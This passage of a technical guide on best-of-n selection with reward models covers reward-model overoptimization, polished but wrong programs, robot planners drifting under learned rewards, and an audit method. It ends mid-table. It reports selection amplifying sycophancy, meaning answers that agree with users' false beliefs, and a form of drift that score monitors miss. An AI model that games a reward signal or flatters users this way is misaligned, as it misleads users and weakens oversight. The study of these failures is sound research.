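Gui and colleagues used a public collection with 32 answers to each prompt, written by four language models from 2024 (Llama 3 8B, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemma 2 9B and GPT-4o mini). The prompts came from five automatically marked tasks: competition mathematics, graduate-level science, multiple-choice knowledge questions, following precise instructions, and short Python programs. Thirteen learned reward models had scored every answer, giving 65 combinations of task and reward model.

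The tail excess for each combination is the share of correct answers among the four highest-scoring candidates for a prompt, minus the share among all 32. A negative value means that the top four are correct less often than candidates drawn at random. The tail excess was negative in six combinations, all on MBPP+, the set of Python problems among the five tasks.

| Reward model on MBPP+ | Rank accuracy | Peak n | Correct answers lost from peak to n = 32 |
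|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus-RM-7B | 54% | 2 | 5.9 points |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 51% | 2 | 4.3 points |
| Nemotron-340B | 48% | 1 | 7.6 points |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 46% | 1 | 4.5 points |
| InternLM2-7B | 45% | 1 | 17.1 points |
| Starling-7B | 39% | 1 | 16.5 points |

Eurus-RM-7B is the only reward model for which quality first rose and then fell by more than chance is likely to explain. Gui and colleagues estimate the fall at between 1.8 and 10.0 percentage points, with 95% confidence. With Starling-7B, InternLM2-7B and Nemotron-340B, selecting from two or more candidates reduced quality. The losses for the other two models are too uncertain to support a firm conclusion.

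All six reward models had a rank accuracy close to or below 50% on MBPP+, so they ranked answers poorly in general, not only among the highest-scoring candidates. An ordinary accuracy test on Python problems would have revealed this. Nemotron-340B is by far the largest of the six, so a large model can have this problem too.

The incorrect programs with top scores looked better than other incorrect programs. They were about 13% longer and more often had valid syntax, the required function name and a description of what the function does, but they were less likely to include examples or checks. Gui and colleagues call these polished errors and do not claim that the polish caused the scores. A reward model that reads a program without running it could plausibly rely on appearance. Running tests first, as Anthropic does in its coding procedure, removes some of these candidates. But wrong programs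 that pass the tests still limit the benefit of drawing more candidates, according to a result by Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan that Khattar and colleagues cite.

Results varied considerably among the four base models in the average. With Eurus-RM-7B, the tail excess was +13 points on programs by Llama 3 8B and −13 points on programs by Claude 3 Haiku, for which correctness fell 17.8 points between the peak and 32 candidates. The sign of the tail excess also varied by base model for the other five reward models in the table. A reward model that has worked with one base model may therefore fail when an operator switches to another base model, even if the task and the scores stay the same.

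Gui and colleagues also tested larger numbers of candidates, up to 256. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote 256 answers to each of 500 competition problems (MATH-500) and 1,319 primary-school problems (GSM8K), and four newer reward models scored them. When the reward models received both question and answer, as is usual, accuracy peaked before 256 candidates in seven of the eight combinations of reward model and problem set, in some cases with as few as 12. Accuracy then fell by at most 0.7 percentage points, and none of the falls was distinguishable from chance. In these tests, extra candidates eventually stopped helping, but there was no sign that they did real harm.

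Accuracy clearly declined when one of the four reward models, Tulu-3 8B, received only the answers to the MATH-500 problems. It peaked at 4 candidates and had fallen by 6.0 points by 256. Gui and colleagues had presented each answer as though it were the user's message, so the reward model was missing the question and also reading text in an unfamiliar role. They can't separate the two causes, but two further tests count against the missing question as the sole cause. The decline was no longer distinguishable from noise when they replaced each question with "[Question omitted]" and kept the normal layout of a user's message and a reply, or when they attached the wrong question to each answer. The formatting of the reward model's input is therefore worth checking when building a selection step, because a mistake there could make a working reward model harmful.

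### Choosing again at every step

The system can also select while an answer is still being written, instead of comparing complete answers. A process reward model scores each step of a solution, so the system can draw several possible next steps, keep the one with the highest score and continue from there. Beam search works similarly but keeps several partial solutions at each step. Both methods let the system drop a bad partial solution early instead of spending computation on finishing it.

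Step-by-step search also applies far more selection than plain best-of-n for about the same amount of generated text. If a solution has 20 steps and the system picks the best of 8 candidates at each one, it generates about as much text as it would for eight complete solutions. But the KL divergences of the separate steps add up, so the total can reach 20 × 1.2, or about 24 nats. Plain best-of-n would need nearly 80 billion complete solutions to reach the same divergence. A small number of candidates per step is therefore not evidence of mild selection, though KL divergence is too poor a basis for comparing different methods to show that step-by-step search is as dangerous as choosing among 80 billion solutions.

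Selecting at each step also gives errors more chances to matter. If selection picks a badly overrated step 1% of the time, a 20-step solution will contain at least one about 18% of the time. Process reward models do overrate steps. Gui and colleagues describe a 2025 test by Bamba and colleagues in which fluent but corrupted reasoning steps could keep their high scores. Gao and colleagues listed beam search among the methods that still needed study. The closest measurements come from robotics, where a controller has to choose again at every moment.

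*Goodhart in the Planner* (Bakshi and Bose, 2026) studies simulated robots that plan with a learned reward model. At each step, the planner draws 256 sequences of 20 actions, each a variation on what a policy trained to imitate demonstrations would do. It averages the sequences, giving more weight to those with higher scores, carries out the first action of the average, and repeats the process. One setting controls how strongly the weights favour high scores. At the extreme, the top-scoring sequence gets all the weight, as in best-of-n.

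On a task that required opening a drawer, the imitating policy alone succeeded every time and earned a true reward of 898. With a reward model trained on 500 simulated comparisons, gentle selection earned 707 and hard selection 504, and hard selection failed to open the drawer in 9 of 20 runs. Hard selection using the true reward earned 1,090, so the reward model caused the drop, not the search. With a reward model trained on 2,000 comparisons, hard selection earned 948 on the drawer task, more than the imitating policy alone. On a second task, sliding a plate, hard selection with that much training data still reduced the true reward from 977 to 319. On a third task, opening a window, selection helped at every amount of training data.

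The worst result came from the reward model with the best test accuracy. One of the researchers compared 300 pairs of drawer clips without knowing which clip was better, and the resulting reward model ordered 97% of new pairs correctly. When this model was used for hard selection, the robot never opened the drawer in 20 runs. Bakshi and Bose trace this to 55 pairs that the researcher had marked as too close to call. When they labeled all 300 pairs in their true order, the robot opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs, but when they left out those 55 pairs, it never did. A planner constantly chooses among close alternatives, and the researcher's labels contained no information about how to order them.

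They also tested ordinary best-of-n, which chooses among slightly altered copies of a single action. When the reward model was trained on 500 comparisons, choosing among 16 or more candidates performed much worse than taking one altered action without selection, scoring 530 against 755 on the drawer task and 375 against 878 on the plate task. With 2,000 comparisons, selection improved performance at every n.

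Within each task, true reward followed a curve of the same form that Gao and colleagues found, a·d − b·d², but with d measured at each planning step. True reward peaked near d = 1.2 on one running task and d = 1.0 on another, which plain best-of-n reaches with about ten and six candidates, respectively. On the drawer and plate tasks, with 500 comparisons, a was negative, so even a little selection lowered true reward. These results come from small networks in simulation, with ten runs in most conditions, so the agreement in the curve's form is more informative than the particular numbers.

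When a robot selects plans repeatedly, harder selection does not always raise the score. For the drawer with simulated labels, the score rose as the true reward fell, as is usual in a downturn. For the plate, and with human labels, harder selection lowered both. Bakshi and Bose interpret this as the planner pursuing plans that look good at first but no longer do when it plans again a moment later. The early choices lead the robot into worse situations, where even the best-scoring option scores poorly. Drift can therefore occur while the average score falls, and a monitor that looks only for suspiciously high scores would miss it.

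### Robots with a faulty simulator

Khattar and colleagues applied plain best-of-n to π0.5, a model that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot actions. They tested it ten times on each of 60 simulated tasks that involve grasping objects properly and avoiding obstacles and human hands. The model generated up to 75 short sequences of actions at a time. A verifier predicted the result of each sequence over the next five control steps and scored it, weighting safety and progress equally. The robot carried out the highest-scoring sequence, and the process repeated.

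Khattar and colleagues used a physics simulator as the verifier instead of a learned reward model, which let them control its errors. In one version, they added random noise with a standard deviation of 10 cm to the predicted positions of objects. In the other two, the simulated arm responded too weakly or too strongly to commands. They could also rescore every chosen action with the unaltered simulator.

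Without selection, the robot finished safely in 43.8% of attempts across all 60 tasks and broke a safety rule in 10.3%. With 75 candidates and an accurate simulator, these figures were 49.8% and 4.5%. With the three faulty simulators, they averaged 47.0% and 9.1%, which preserved about half of the gain in safe completion but only a fifth of the reduction in violations.

Results did get worse on some groups of tasks. On the hardest tasks near human hands, with an over-responsive simulated arm, safe completion fell from 82% at 30 candidates to 70% at 75, and violations rose from 10% to 18%. When Khattar and colleagues ran 18 attempts per task instead of ten, safe completion fell by a similar amount, from 77% to 64%. A similar reversal on easy obstacle tasks looked weaker with the extra attempts. On one task, handing over a soda can, completion fell from five attempts in ten to one in ten. The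 researchers say they picked out these groups after seeing the results, so the groups illustrate what can go wrong but are poor evidence of how often it does.

The more persuasive evidence concerns individual decisions. An unsafe action can win because its progress score outweighs a predicted violation, which an operator could prevent by considering only actions predicted to be safe. It can also win because the simulator predicts no violation. Khattar and colleagues replayed the same saved decisions, made with noisy object positions, under a rule that excluded every action with a predicted violation. The number of unsafe winners still rose from 95 with 5 candidates to 161 with 75. No filter based on the simulator's predictions can catch these actions, and a larger pool contains more of them.

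A further test used soft best-of-n, which picks a candidate at random, favoring higher scores, instead of always taking the top one. With 75 candidates and the under-responsive arm, the best setting raised safe completion from 48.7% to 53.0% and cut violations from 7.8% to 5.2%. Safe completion rose from 47.8% to 52.2% with the over-responsive arm, but only from 44.5% to 45.8% with noisy positions. Very soft selection lost most of the benefit, and no single setting was best in all cases.

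Two of those completion rates are higher than the 49.8% from an accurate simulator with ordinary best-of-n. This may be chance, since each figure is uncertain by about three points and the best of several settings will look slightly better than it is. Or looking five steps ahead may be an imperfect guide, so that always taking the top score is a mistake even with perfect predictions. Khattar and colleagues also refitted the weights on safety and progress. This improved results on the hardest tasks near human hands, but across all the evaluated tasks it lowered safe completion with the under-responsive arm from 54.2% to 48.8%.

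### Old downturns and new plateaus

Gao and colleagues found that quality eventually fell, whereas Gui and colleagues found one firm downturn in 65 combinations. Much of the difference comes from how many candidates each study compared, since the 65 combinations stop at 32. On the invented curve with b = 0.25, quality at 32 candidates is 96% of its peak and still rising, so a study that stopped there would miss the downturn at 147. Such curves are also nearly flat around the peak, which makes a small decline hard to detect. The seven early peaks followed by falls of under one point are equally consistent with a gentle curve just past its peak and with a plateau.

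Many of the reward models in the 2022 experiments were also tiny, and each learned from at most 90,000 synthetic comparisons, while the recent ones have between about a billion and 340 billion parameters. A smaller b should move the peak to a much larger n, consistent with the trend Gao and colleagues measured. The failures on MBPP+ show that this improvement is specific to the task, since a reward model can be good at mathematics and still do worse than chance on programs.

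The two studies also define quality differently. A gold score has no lower limit and falls with every small deterioration in style or completeness. The share of correct answers changes only when a selected answer goes from right to wrong, so it records no loss when an answer becomes longer and more tedious but stays correct. That definition is reasonable for mathematics but not for summaries or medical advice, and the recent counts cover no tasks like those.

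An operator who chooses among 32 answers to mathematics or factual questions is more likely to waste computation than to lose quality. The evidence does not support the same conclusion for programs, robots or selection that repeats at every step. None of the recent tests compared thousands of candidates per prompt or used answers from the strongest base models of 2026.

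## Choosing a reward model for selection

Six of the thirteen reward models that Gui and colleagues tested failed on Python programs, so an operator needs a way to tell which models fail before relying on one.

Plain best-of-n uses only the order of the scores within a prompt, so the reward model has to rank better answers above worse ones, especially near the top of the ranking if n is large. Its scores don't need to be comparable across prompts or match the Bradley–Terry probabilities.

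### From two answers to many

Most benchmarks report rank accuracy. For answers that are either right or wrong, it has an exact meaning for selection. Suppose a share p of the base model's answers to a prompt are correct, and the correct answer outscores the incorrect one in a share A of mixed pairs. Two random candidates are both correct with probability p² and mixed with probability 2p(1 − p). The chance that the higher-scoring one is correct is therefore

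p² + 2pA(1 − p) = p + p(1 − p)(2A − 1)

If half the answers are correct and the reward model scores a correct answer above an incorrect one 75% of the time, picking the higher-scoring of two candidates raises the share of correct outputs from 50% to 62.5%. For a given share of correct answers, this rank accuracy determines the gain from best-of-2 but not the result of best-of-64.

A test with four answers checks slightly more of the top of the ranking, but not enough to expose a rare fault. The reward model from the earlier example, which ranks perfectly except that the 1% of answers it scores highest are worthless, would pick the best of four base-model answers about 96% of the time. That would look excellent on a leaderboard, but with 100 candidates the same model does worse than a random pick.

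### What the benchmarks measure

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) uses the four-answer format. It has 1,865 prompts in six domains: factual accuracy, precise instructions (such as "Answer without the letter u"), mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and questions with several right answers. In the first five, one of the four answers is right and must receive the highest score, so guessing succeeds 25% of the time. In the last, every right answer must outscore every wrong one. That domain's score also gives credit for a wide gap between right and wrong answers. Someone using plain best-of-n can ignore the size of that gap.

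Malik and colleagues then tested whether reward models with higher benchmark scores select better answers. An open language model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, generated 16 answers to each prompt from seven standard tests, including mathematics, programming and factual questions. Each of 113 reward models then picked one answer per prompt. The reward models' average benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with the average quality of the answers they picked. Factual accuracy was the most predictive benchmark domain.

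That correlation is strong, but it is easier to get a high correlation when the reward models vary widely in quality, and these 113 ranged from poor to very good. The correlation is less helpful for choosing between two good reward models. If both measures are normally distributed, a reward model that leads another by half a standard deviation on the benchmark also selects better about 73% of the time. The correlation was also measured with only one base model and one number of candidates, 16. A reward model whose selections get worse beyond 20 candidates could look as good at 16 as one whose selections keep improving up to 1,000.

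*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) is the source of the 32-answer pools in which Gui and colleagues found the failures on programs. Its benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), also includes 16,038 pairs of answers on which users of the website Chatbot Arena had voted. Frick and colleagues used nine reward models to train nine copies of Llama 3.1 8B, collected 12,190 votes on a group of models that included these copies, and compared the results with the reward models' benchmark scores. The paper's headline correlation of 0.77 comes from this comparison, so it applies to training with a reward model, not to best-of-n.

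The best reward model for training may not be the best for selection. The copy trained with InternLM2-7B was the third most popular of the nine, yet InternLM2-7B had the largest loss of the six reward models that failed at selecting Python programs. Its rank accuracy was 73% on mathematics and 44% on programs, and its average across these and three other tasks was an unremarkable 60%. When Frick and colleagues gave more weight to each reward model's weakest categories, the correlation with users' votes rose to 0.80. They suggest that a model in training can exploit any domain where the reward model is weak. Best-of-n selection also gives poor answers to prompts from a weak domain, however high the reward model's average is.

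For selection, PPE's pools are more useful than its headline figure, because anyone can use them to compute how correctness changes on each task for each n up to 32. The pools omit some difficult cases, since Frick and colleagues dropped most prompts for which fewer than 10% or more than 90% of the answers were correct. A large n could help a good reward model most on prompts with few correct answers, which also have the most wrong answers for a poor model to overrate.

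*RM-Bench* (2024) focuses on subtle errors. According to *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026), such a test checks whether a reward model still picks the better answer when length, formatting and style favor the worse one. Reward models with higher RM-Bench scores also produced larger best-of-n gains on programming and mathematics, though the candidates came from only one base model.

A benchmark focused on one kind of task can predict how well a reward model selects outputs for that task better than a broader benchmark can. *IF-RewardBench* (2026) covers instruction following. Across 15 judges, its scores agreed more closely with best-of-8 results than existing benchmarks' scores did. The paper also reports that RewardBench 2 is approaching saturation, which will make that benchmark less able to distinguish the strongest models.

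The top model on RewardBench 2, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, did poorly on the writing tasks in *From Coarse to Fine* (2026). It scored 75.4 on the paper's correlation measure, while a reward model of similar size trained for writing scored 94.6 and human annotators scored 95.7. The writing model had an advantage because the same researchers built both it and the test, but an ordinary 7-billion-parameter language model asked to act as a judge also beat the Skywork model, scoring 85.4.

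Individual taste is even harder to predict. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) ranks reward models by how well they identify the answer that suits a particular user. Its rank correlation with best-of-n results was only 0.26, compared with 0.09 for two alternative benchmarks. These values suggest that only six reward models were ranked, too few for any of the correlations to be clearly different from zero.

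### Preferences that selection amplifies

Giving even a small weight to an irrelevant feature can have a large effect on which answers are selected. Suppose the score equals true quality plus 0.3 times the answer's length, with quality and length independent, normally distributed and measured in standard deviations. Length then accounts for only 8% of the variation in scores. But if lengths have a standard deviation of 100 words, the highest-scoring of 16 candidates is on average about 50 words longer than a typical candidate, and the highest-scoring of 1,000 is about 93 words longer.

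Some reward models prefer longer answers and others prefer shorter ones. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five on primary-school mathematics problems. For each problem they had a wrong answer, a correct answer of about the same length (171 words on average), and a padded version of the correct answer (477 words). An older reward model did no better than chance at picking the correct answer when both were of normal length, but it usually preferred the padded correct answer to the wrong one. Several newer models had the opposite bias, and sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one. Their developers had chosen training data to remove the preference for length, and appear to have overcorrected.

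The effect of a length preference also depends on the task. Frick and colleagues included a baseline that ranks answers by length alone. Its rank accuracy was between 48% and 52% on four of the five tasks, but 31% on Python programs, where the longer program was usually the wrong one. A length bias that does little harm in mathematics can therefore seriously harm selection among programs.

Confident wording also raises scores. Fein and colleagues added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" to some answers. All five reward models scored wrong answers higher without this hedge than with it. When only the correct answer carried the hedge, accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. In the wrist example, a candidate with an honest hedge about healing times would be at a disadvantage against fifteen more confident ones, and the disadvantage would grow with n.

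Fein and colleagues also found that reward models favour or penalise answers that resemble the writing of particular language models. This matters most when an operator mixes candidates from two base models, because style can then affect which base model's answer the reward model selects.

#### Agreement with the user

People sometimes prefer an answer that confirms what they already believe, and a reward model can learn this preference from their choices. Researchers call the resulting behaviour sycophancy. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested its effect on selection with the reward model used to train Anthropic's Claude 2. They drew up to 32 answers per prompt from a version of Claude 1.3 and measured how often the highest-scoring answer adopted a wrong answer the user had suggested, or repeated a user's mistake about who wrote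 a poem. Both became less common as the number of answers grew, so on these prompts the reward model favoured accuracy over agreement.

In a harder test, Sharma and colleagues drew 4,096 answers for each of 266 common misconceptions from a base model instructed to agree with the user. For the misconceptions that were hardest to recognise as false, the Claude 2 reward model still picked a sycophantic answer about 75% of the time. An ideal judge that always prefers a truthful answer would have picked one about 25% of the time, because in those cases the pool contained no truthful answer. So when a truthful answer was available, the reward model picked a sycophantic one about two-thirds of the time.

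Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show how an average improvement can hide harm to some users. For each factual question in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30 to 40% of prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average score. When they applied best-of-n, sycophancy rose with n on those prompts and fell on the rest.

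The best-of-2 formula also describes this effect if p is the share of answers that agree with the mistake. If the base model agrees 20% of the time and agreeing answers win 60% of mixed pairs, choosing between two candidates raises the rate of agreement to 23.2%. If the base model never agrees with the mistake, selection can't raise the rate. Average scores aren't always a reliable guide at large n. Shapira and colleagues point out that a few agreeing answers with extremely high scores can reverse the direction of the effect.

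In their experiment, however, the difference in averages predicted the direction, even though they had measured it on answers from a different base model. An operator can therefore look for vulnerable prompts in advance by writing questions that contain a false belief and comparing the scores of answers that agree with it to those of answers that correct it.

#### Persuasive but wrong

Sharma and colleagues also compared sycophantic answers directly with truthful ones. Each sycophantic answer had scored highest among 4,096 candidates under another reward model, so it was detailed and persuasive. The Claude 2 reward model preferred the sycophantic answer to a brief correction in 95% of cases. A truthful answer that explained why the user was wrong usually won, but it still lost 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions.

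The brief corrections contained no error, so most of that 95% reflects a preference for developed arguments over short, correct statements. A large pool is likely to contain at least one well-argued wrong answer, which may score higher than a short correct one. The process reward models that gave high scores to fluent but corrupted reasoning steps had a similar weakness.

More labels of the same kind may not fix this, because a reward model can't learn to penalise an error from the choices of labellers who can't detect it. Sharma and colleagues had five crowd workers without internet access compare each sycophantic answer with a truthful explanation. The workers generally preferred the truthful explanation, but less reliably for harder misconceptions.

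### One number, a score per step, or a written critique

The reward models discussed so far have mostly been scalar models, which read an answer once and output one number. A language model can also act as a judge, writing out its reasoning before it rates an answer or picks the better of two. The table compares the two types on RewardBench 2, with each model's percentage score overall and in three domains.

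| Model | Type | All six domains | Factual accuracy | Precise instructions | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | Scalar | 84.1 | 84.6 | 66.3 | 77.6 |
| LMUnit, 72 billion parameters | Judge | 82.1 | 87.2 | 54.4 | 72.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Judge | 79.5 | 75.5 | 61.9 | 89.8 |
| QRM-Gemma-2-27B | Scalar | 76.7 | 78.5 | 37.2 | 70.0 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Judge | 76.5 | 82.7 | 41.9 | 74.9 |

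A small scalar model scores highest overall, but Gemini 2.5 Pro is well ahead in mathematics, where a judge can work through the problem. Malik and colleagues tried two prompting methods for each judge and reported the better result, which slightly favours the judges. But these judges date from 2025, and newer language models would probably do better.

PPE shows a similar division. With one prompt, Claude 3.5 reached a rank accuracy of 86% on mathematics, against 79% for the best scalar model, but only 54% on Python programs, against 74%. With a prompt from another evaluation, its accuracy on mathematics fell to 63%, so an operator has to test a judge and its prompt together.

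Neither benchmark gives the two types equal computation. Suppose a judge the same size as the base model writes a critique as long as each answer. Best-of-16 with this judge would then take about as much computation as best-of-32 with a scalar model that needs little computation to score each answer. In the Gaussian case, the expected quality of the selected answer is the correlation between score and quality multiplied by the expected maximum of n standard normal draws, which is 1.77 for 16 candidates and 2.07 for 32. The judge's correlation must therefore be 17% higher to match the scalar model. If the scalar model has a rank accuracy of 75%, the judge needs about 81%.

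This hurdle gets lower as n grows, because doubling a large pool adds less than doubling a small one. But judges that compare answers in pairs become awkward to use with large pools. With 32 candidates, comparing every pair takes 496 comparisons. A knockout tournament takes only 31, but one mistake can eliminate the best answer. Rating each answer separately avoids pairwise comparisons, but if ten answers tie for the highest rating, say 9 out of 10, the system must choose among them at random.

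Process reward models can also rank finished solutions, but then the operator must decide how to combine the step scores. If one solution has nineteen steps scored 0.95 and one scored 0.10, and another has all twenty steps scored 0.90, the first has the higher average (0.91) even though one of its steps is probably wrong. Ranking by the lowest step score, or by the product of all the scores, picks the second. Neither rule helps when the wrong step receives a high score, and in a long solution a single underrated step can eliminate a correct answer.

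### Making a reward model more resistant

The easiest correction is to change the reward model's input, which requires no training. Sharma and colleagues placed a short exchange before each conversation they scored, in which the user asks for truthful answers and the assistant agrees to give them. With this addition, the Claude 2 reward model consistently selected less sycophantic answers under best-of-n. Changing the input format can also do harm, as it did when Tulu-3 8B received answers without questions, so any such addition needs its own test.

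An operator can also subtract a penalty from the score when an answer endorses a user's false claim. Shapira and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which this penalty reduced sycophancy under best-of-n. The penalty requires a detector that can identify both false claims and agreement with them, including agreement conveyed by selective framing. At large n, selection will tend to favour answers whose agreement the detector misses.

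Fein and colleagues remove a bias from inside the reward model. For length, they average the model's final internal state, a list of numbers, over padded correct answers, do the same for concise ones, and subtract. The difference is a direction, p, scaled to length 1, that represents padding. They then replace each internal state h with

h − (p · h) p

before the last layer turns it into a score. This reduced the biases for length, hedging and the position of an answer without significantly lowering accuracy on RewardBench 2. It worked poorly for sycophancy and for sensitivity to a particular model's style, which don't correspond to a single direction.

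They also warn that a correction fitted across many prompts may not carry over to best-of-n. For example, hard questions may get longer answers and lower scores. Length would then correlate with low scores across prompts, so a formula fitted to all prompts together would add points to long answers, even if the reward model already favours longer answers to the same prompt. Best-of-n selects among answers to the same prompt, so the correction has to remove the bias among those answers.

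Changing how reward models are trained is a more general remedy, though there is little evidence specific to best-of-n. *APLOT* (2025) trains reward models with an adaptive margin, which varies how far the preferred answer's score must exceed the other's. The researchers trained on 40,000 comparisons and tested selection on 300 prompts of a kind absent from the training data, with candidates from two base models. They used a larger reward model's score as a stand-in for true quality, and this score kept rising for the selected answers over the whole range of n tested. As in the 2022 experiments, errors that both reward models share may make the gain look too large.

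Training data affects how well a reward model performs in each domain. When Malik and colleagues trained their own reward models, one public data set helped most with safety and staying on topic, another helped most with factual accuracy, and combining the two gave the best average for every starting model. For mathematics, the starting model mattered more than the training data. Reward models built on Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct beat those built on Llama models ten times as large. In PPE, an 8-billion-parameter model had the best rank accuracy on Python programs, 74%, while the 70-billion-parameter model with the best average reached 68%. The smaller model's developers had designed its training data to counteract known biases, but the two models differ in other ways too, so the training data may not explain the whole difference.

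A reward model used for training works best when it comes from the same family as the model it trains. Malik and colleagues found a large loss of performance otherwise. They saw no comparable problem in selection, where benchmark scores still predicted results, so someone using best-of-n can consider reward models from any family. The comparisons used to train the reward model should include answers from the base model in use, because a reward model that works with one base model may fail with another.

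Collecting comparisons near the top of the ranking also makes sense. Two random answers to a prompt both fall in the top 1% only once in 10,000 pairs, so a training set of 100,000 random pairs would contain about ten such comparisons. Yet with 64 candidates, about half of all winners come from the top 1%. Instead of pairing answers at random, an operator can draw 64 answers, score them, and ask people to compare the highest-scoring few. Many of these comparisons will be close, but they may still be worth the effort. In a small simulated experiment by Bakshi and Bose, a drawer-opening robot failed in every run when its reward model was trained without the closest pairs. The size of the benefit for text is uncertain because the experiment was small and did not involve text.

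### A checklist for choosing

1. Find the benchmark domain closest to the task and judge reward models on that, ignoring the overall average. Reject any whose rank accuracy there is near 50%.
2. Among those left, give the most weight to tests in which one base model wrote all the candidates for a prompt, with n close to the intended number.
3. Write prompts that contain a user's mistake, and pairs of answers that differ only in padding, layout or hedging. Compare the scores within each prompt.
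4. If a judge looks better than a scalar model, repeat the comparison at equal cost, giving the scalar model more candidates.
5. Confirm that the system presents prompts and answers in the format the reward model saw in training.
6. Before switching selection on, label a sample of candidates from the actual base model and measure the quality of the winners at the intended n.

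## Measuring drift on a labelled pool of candidates

Benchmarks can rule out poor reward models, but the answers they contain usually come from base models other than the operator's, and often from other tasks. To measure drift in a particular system, an operator needs candidates from that system's own base model, each with a reward model score and a label of true quality. One pool of candidates per prompt is enough to estimate the quality of the answer the reward model would select from n candidates, for every n up to the size of the pool. This audit has six steps.

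### Step 1: choose a yardstick for true quality

Automatic tests, where they exist, can label every candidate, but they cover only what someone thought to test. A program can pass all its tests and still be wrong, and a check on the final answer to a mathematics problem doesn't assess the explanation. Tests can also mark a correct answer wrong because of its formatting. Gui and colleagues marked mathematics by looking for a final answer in a box and comparing it with the reference. When the reward model Tulu-3 8B scored answers without their questions, accuracy in the top 1% of its ranking was 3.1 percentage points below the average for all answers. The share of answers with a box was also 2.6 points lower in the top 1% than in the rest, so part of the measured loss may come from missing boxes rather than wrong answers.

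Experts can judge qualities that no test covers, but they are expensive, they disagree, and they can approve an answer that doesn't meet the user's need. An expert might give full marks to an accurate account of how long a broken wrist takes to heal, when the user most needed to know which symptoms would require a return to hospital. OpenAI acknowledges that human preferences can fail to measure what people really care about, and sets the problem aside. Written instructions telling labellers to consider what would happen if the user acted on the answer can reduce such mistakes. Labellers also need enough time and reference material to catch a persuasive error.

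Users' choices between two answers show which one they prefer, but a user who asks about a wrist problem often can't tell which answer is right. The choice then depends on how clear and confident each answer is and whether it agrees with what the user already believed. The same features can mislead a reward model trained on such choices.

A stronger reward model can label large pools at little cost. In the WebGPT project, Nakano and colleagues trained a second reward model on a separate part of their human comparisons and used it to judge the answers that the first had selected. It predicted human preference well up to 64 candidates. They expected its scores to be too high at much larger n, because selection would eventually find answers that both models overrate. *The Devil Is in the Details* (2025) uses GPT-4o in the same role, to judge 64 answers to each question about an image. Before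 relying on such a model, an operator should have people label some of the answers selected at the largest n, where errors that the two models share are most likely to appear.

Using one judge for both selection and evaluation also makes the winner's rating too high on average. A language model judge may rate the same answer differently on two occasions, and selecting the highest rating favours answers that happened to be overrated (the winner's curse). *Holdout Best-of-N* (Shah and Li, 2026) analyses two remedies. The operator can rate the winner again and use only the new rating. Or, with three saved ratings per answer, the operator can select by the average of two, evaluate the winner with the third, and repeat with each rating held out in turn. Both remedies remove the bias from random errors, but not the bias of a judge that consistently overrates long answers.

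#### Average quality and win rate

Pairwise choices give a win rate, which is how often people prefer the selected answer to another answer, counting a tie as half a win. The other answer can be a random one from the base model or a fixed reference. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, argue that the win rate is often the more meaningful measure. When people only compare answers, the data contain no direct evidence of how much better one answer is than another, so an average quality score depends partly on the model used to fit the choices.

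A win rate gives a disastrous answer the same weight as a slightly disappointing one. Suppose 99% of the base model's answers have qualities spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the other 1% are dangerous, with a quality of −20. The reward model ranks the ordinary answers perfectly but ranks the dangerous ones above them. When it selects from 16 candidates, the selected answer beats a random one about 80% of the time, but average quality falls from 0.30 to −2.2 because 15% of the selected answers are dangerous. The reward model still orders 98% of pairs correctly. Sriraman and Block prove that, in general, a small rate of pairwise errors places no useful limit on the loss of average quality.

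The two measures agree when every answer is either right or wrong. The win rate against a random answer from the base model is then 50% plus half the increase in the percentage of correct answers. If selection raises correctness from 60% to 70%, the win rate is 55%. For open-ended tasks where a rare bad answer could do serious harm, labellers should record how bad an answer is as well as which of two answers they prefer.

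### Step 2: draw, score and label the candidates

For each prompt, the operator draws K candidates from the base model, using the same model version, instructions, temperature and length limit that users will get. The prompts should be a random sample of those real users send. K must be at least the largest n under consideration, and preferably several times larger.

The audit's selection step must also match the one in use, including any filter that removes candidates before scoring. If the system averages several ratings from a judge, the audit must average the same number. Averaging more ratings doesn't always lead to better selections. In an example by Shah and Li, two candidates have true qualities of 0 and 0.5, and each rating is one point too high or too low with equal probability. Selecting on a single rating gives an average quality of 0.375, while selecting on the average of two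 gives 0.344.

Duplicates and failed answers should stay in the pool, because the base model will also produce them in use. Missing scores should be recorded. Gui and colleagues excluded 31 cases in which the scores from Nemotron-340B were not numbers, which is reasonable in a study, but a deployed system has to handle such cases. People who label the candidates should see them in random order and without their scores.

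### Step 3: compute the whole curve from one pool

To estimate quality at n = 8, Nakano and colleagues average the winner's quality over every set of eight candidates in the pool at once. A pool of 32 contains about 10.5 million such sets, whereas drawing eight candidates at a time and labelling each winner would use the pool as only four separate groups.

To do this, sort the candidates for one prompt from the lowest score to the highest, so that the candidate of rank j has the j-th lowest score. This candidate wins a set of n only if the other n − 1 members come from the j − 1 candidates below it. Writing C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b items from a, with C(a, b) = 0 when b is larger than a, the candidate wins C(j − 1, n − 1) of the C(K, n) possible sets. The estimated quality of the selected answer is the average of the labels q(j) with these shares as weights:

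V(n) = Σ q(j) × C(j − 1, n − 1) / C(K, n), with j running from 1 to K

Suppose a pool has four candidates whose labels, in ascending order of score, are 0, 1, 1 and 0. The reward model gave the lowest score to one wrong answer, as it should, but gave the highest score to the other.

| n | Weight of rank 1 (label 0) | Rank 2 (label 1) | Rank 3 (label 1) | Rank 4 (label 0) | Estimated quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
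| 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0.5 |
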